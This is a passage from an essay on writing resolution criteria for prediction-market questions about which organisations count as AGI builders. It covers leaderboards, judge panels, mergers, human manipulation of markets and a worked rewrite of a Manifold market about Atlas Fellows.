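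Writers can also rely on a list that somebody else maintains. Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* uses Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes. If two companies are still tied after the other tie-breaks, the one that comes first alphabetically wins. If the leaderboard is offline, Polymarket will wait for it to return, and if it shuts down permanently, Polymarket will use another source.

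The criteria also need to specify the leaderboard's settings. Polymarket's *Which company has top AI model end of June?* uses the same leaderboard with "style control" switched on, which adjusts for things like the length and formatting of answers. The same models can rank differently when it is switched off.

No comparable list of AGI builders has become standard. The long list of AI questions written for Open Philanthropy in 2023 includes a note that it might be valuable for a group to keep a record of "leading labs" over time. Such a group could number and date each edition. Parallel Forecast's *Guidelines* do this for a dictionary of forecasting terms, so that a question can keep the definition it started with. But one change in the group's method could affect every question that relied on its latest edition.

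The remaining option is a panel of judges. The 2023 list assigns many of its questions to a "resolution council", which would give its best estimate of things that nobody publishes, such as the Chinese government's total spending on training AI models. Metaculus uses Resolution Councils for questions it considers especially important. Each question's criteria name the person or group who will decide, and Metaculus may appoint a replacement if a member is unavailable.

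A panel can deal with a company the question's author didn't foresee, and it can interpret a research plan, which the stated-aim test requires. But it takes experts' time, and its rulings can be hard to predict, although published examples help. Manifold's other market about Atlas Fellows, which resolves according to its creator's opinion, lists admirable projects that fall just short, such as studying hard subjects in college to work on global problems later.

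The voting rule also affects how often a question gets an answer. Under Manifold's guidance for moderators, if a market's creator can't be reached and the criteria are unclear, three moderators must all agree on a reading or cancel the market. Suppose each independently has an 80% chance of favouring YES. They will all favour YES 51% of the time (0.8^3), and they will disagree and cancel the market 48% of the time. With a majority vote, the market would resolve YES about 90% of the time and never be cancelled, but traders would have less protection from a doubtful ruling.

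### When organisations change

The organisations may change before the deadline, whichever device a writer chooses. In Manifold's market on whether Yann LeCun's startup would be worth $100 million, the purchase price would decide the outcome if another company bought the startup first, and the market would resolve NO if the startup closed. Those rules work for a question about value. For a question about who counts as an AGI builder, the resolver should apply the test again to a merged organisation on the day of the merger and count it once if it passes. If the question is about money or staff, the criteria should also specify whether to include the whole company or only its AI division, because the figures for SpaceX and the former xAI would be very different.

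The criteria should follow the legal entity, so that renaming an organisation neither adds nor removes an AGI builder. If a research group inside a company is not a legal entity, the resolver can follow the parent company's own account of which group replaced it.

When another company hires away most of a startup's staff, the startup may keep its name, website and stated aims. This happened in different ways at Adept, Inflection and Character.AI. A reasonable rule is that if the chief executive and at least half the technical staff leave for the same employer within three months, the startup's earlier statements of its aims no longer count. The new employer has to pass the test on its own statements or work. Both thresholds are arbitrary, and the resolver would often have to rely on news reports for staff numbers.

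If an organisation changes its mission statement, which version counts depends on the question. If the question asks how many AGI builders there will be at the end of 2029, the count should include only organisations that pass the test on that date. If it asks whether an Atlas Fellow will ever found one, passing at any time before the deadline is enough, even if the founder later gives up on building AGI. In both cases, the resolver should use dated copies of web pages, since companies can edit their pages without telling anyone.

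The most awkward case is an organisation that adopts a label to trigger a resolution. In October 2025, Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, ended an earnings call by reading out "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3". People had been betting on which words would be said on the call, in a market worth $84,000 according to Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025). S&P Global (2026) reports that the stunt moved more than $80,000 in wagers.

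Traders can also pay someone else to change the outcome. Gil describes a Polymarket question about how many times the rapper Soulja Boy would tweet in a week, where deleted tweets reduced the total. Someone tipped him a couple of hundred dollars during a live stream and offered more if he deleted tweets, which he did. At least one trader made $30,000.

Someone might be able to influence how a question resolves just by adding a sentence about AGI to a small startup's website. The criteria should require the company to maintain the claim for six months, and should tell the resolver to ignore it if there is good evidence that someone made it to influence the question. Such evidence will often be missing, so a question writer who is seriously worried about manipulation should also require something expensive to fake, such as a trained model.

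### The letter or the author's intent

Even with these rules, some cases will fit a question's wording but not its purpose, or the reverse. Metaculus follows the written text whenever it can. Its administrators normally ignore a question's background section when resolving it, and they are cautious about clarifying an open question because changing its meaning could hurt the scores of people who have already forecast.

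Mowshowitz does nearly the opposite in *Zvi's Manifold Markets House Rules*. If the description of one of his markets doesn't match its clear intent, he will correct it as soon as someone points this out. Anyone who bets before then does so at their own risk.

Manifold's founders argued from the start for relying on the market creator's judgement. In *Create a prediction market in two minutes on Manifold*, they said that the strict criteria of existing markets lead people to ask only what is easy to check, like a drunk who searches under a streetlight because the light is better there.

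*Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that with enough money at stake, ambiguous criteria would lead traders to research the creator's opinions instead of the event. A commenter replied that detailed criteria also have a drawback, because each added condition makes it more likely that the rules and the headline question will have different answers.

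The commenter's example was a market on Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, about whether the government would forgive student debt. The rules defined the kind of debt relief that would count but also required a law or an executive order. In 2022 the Biden administration announced a large relief programme that used neither, and many traders who had relied on the headline lost money.

The commenter thought debt relief had clearly happened and that the market had failed. That is less obvious in hindsight, because courts blocked the programme before it cancelled any debt, and the Supreme Court struck it down in 2023. The technical condition was a poor match for the headline, but resolving the question by its intent would still have led to an argument over whether announcing debt relief was the same as forgiving debt.

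Asking the people involved doesn't always help resolve a question. In Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* market, traders looked to two researchers for a clear statement. One trader worried that a researcher might admit losing under the literal wording but still claim to have been right in spirit.

A sensible compromise is to use the question author's intent to choose between reasonable readings of unclear words, but not to overrule clear wording. This is fair only if the author states the intent in advance. *Systematizing Epistemics* points out that such guidance is especially useful when experts will judge the outcome. In the Atlas Fellow market, a trader asked about a marketplace for AI chips. The author could have answered that in advance by writing something like "I want to know whether fellows will try to build AGI themselves."

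On Manifold, a creator can also resolve a borderline case to a percentage. Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* gives the example of an outcome that counts as "75% YES", so each YES share pays 0.75 mana. This is often fairer than forcing a yes or no, though traders may argue about why it was 75% and not 60%.

### Rewriting the Atlas Fellow question

The original market counts a startup that "identifies as" working towards AGI or something similar. Some of its other terms also need to be more precise. "By 2030" could mean the beginning or the end of that year, although Manifold gives 2029 as the closing year. A rewritten question could end at midnight UTC on 31 December 2029. It could count anyone on an archived copy of the fellowship's own list as a fellow, and accept a valuation only if it came from a takeover or a sale of shares to outside investors.

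With those terms settled, the question would resolve YES if a fellow had co-founded a company worth at least $1 million that met one of these conditions before the deadline:

- **Self-description version:** for six months in a row, the company has said on its website or through its chief executive that it is itself building "AGI", "artificial general intelligence", "human-level AI" or "superintelligence".
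- **Stated-aim version:** the company has published a research plan, and at least two of three named judges think its most likely aim is AI that can do nearly all intellectual tasks about as well as a skilled adult.
- **Actual-work version:** the company has itself trained a general-purpose model using at least 10^25 FLOP, according to its own figures or Epoch AI's best estimate. Training by other developers doesn't count.

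Suppose fellows have founded three companies, each worth $5 million. The first runs a marketplace where AI developers rent chips, and its founders say they want to help others build AGI. The second sells appointment-booking software for dentists that runs on another company's model. Its website has carried the slogan "Building AGI for dentists" for a year. The third trains models on video to learn how the physical world works. Its founders avoid the term "AGI", but their research plan describes a machine that could learn any office job as well as a person. Its largest training run so far used 10^23 FLOP.

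| Company | Self-description | Stated aim | Actual work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip marketplace | NO | NO | NO |
| Dental software startup | YES | NO | NO |
| World-model company | NO | Probably YES | NO |

The chip marketplace fails the self-description version because of the word "itself". Without that word, a resolver would have to decide whether helping others build AGI is enough. The marketplace also has no research plan for an AI system, and its customers do the training.

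The dental startup passes the self-description version even though AGI for a single profession is nearly a contradiction. Excluding slogans wouldn't fix this, because the founders could make the same claim in a full sentence. The judges in the stated-aim version would easily reject the startup, since it has published no plan for building anything general.

The result for the world-model company depends on one sentence in its plan, about the ability to learn any office job. That ability brings the company's aim much closer to AGI. If the plan had been as vague about ability as the early summary of LeCun's startup, the judges might have voted NO. The table says "probably" because the judges could still disagree about whether office jobs cover nearly all intellectual tasks.

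In the actual-work version, the valuation condition hardly matters. At 30% of its peak speed for 8-bit operations, an H100 chip would need about 4.7 million hours to perform 10^25 operations. If renting a chip costs $2 an hour, the run would cost more than $9 million, so a company that can afford it is almost certainly worth more than $1 million. This version is therefore about whether a fellow will run a large AI developer, and its probability should be far lower than the original market's 92%.

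The best version depends on how the answer will be used. The stated-aim version suits researchers studying intentions, if they can find judges. They can use self-descriptions to find candidates quickly, as long as they also search for companies like the third one. The version based on actual work is better for tracking capability, preferably with a threshold that rises with the largest training runs, because a run that was large in 2024 may be ordinary by 2029.

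Regulators also need a test based on what companies actually do, because if a law covered only companies that claim to be building AGI, a company could easily escape it by dropping the claim. But companies have to know in advance whether a law applies to them, so a fixed threshold with regular reviews suits regulators better.

The Atlas Fellow market's author seems to have been interested in what the fellows would try to do, so the stated-aim version is the closest match. But it requires three people to read research plans in 2030, and volunteers may be hard to find for a play-money market. If nobody volunteers, the self-description version is a reasonable substitute, though it could resolve YES because a dental software company describes itself as building AGI.
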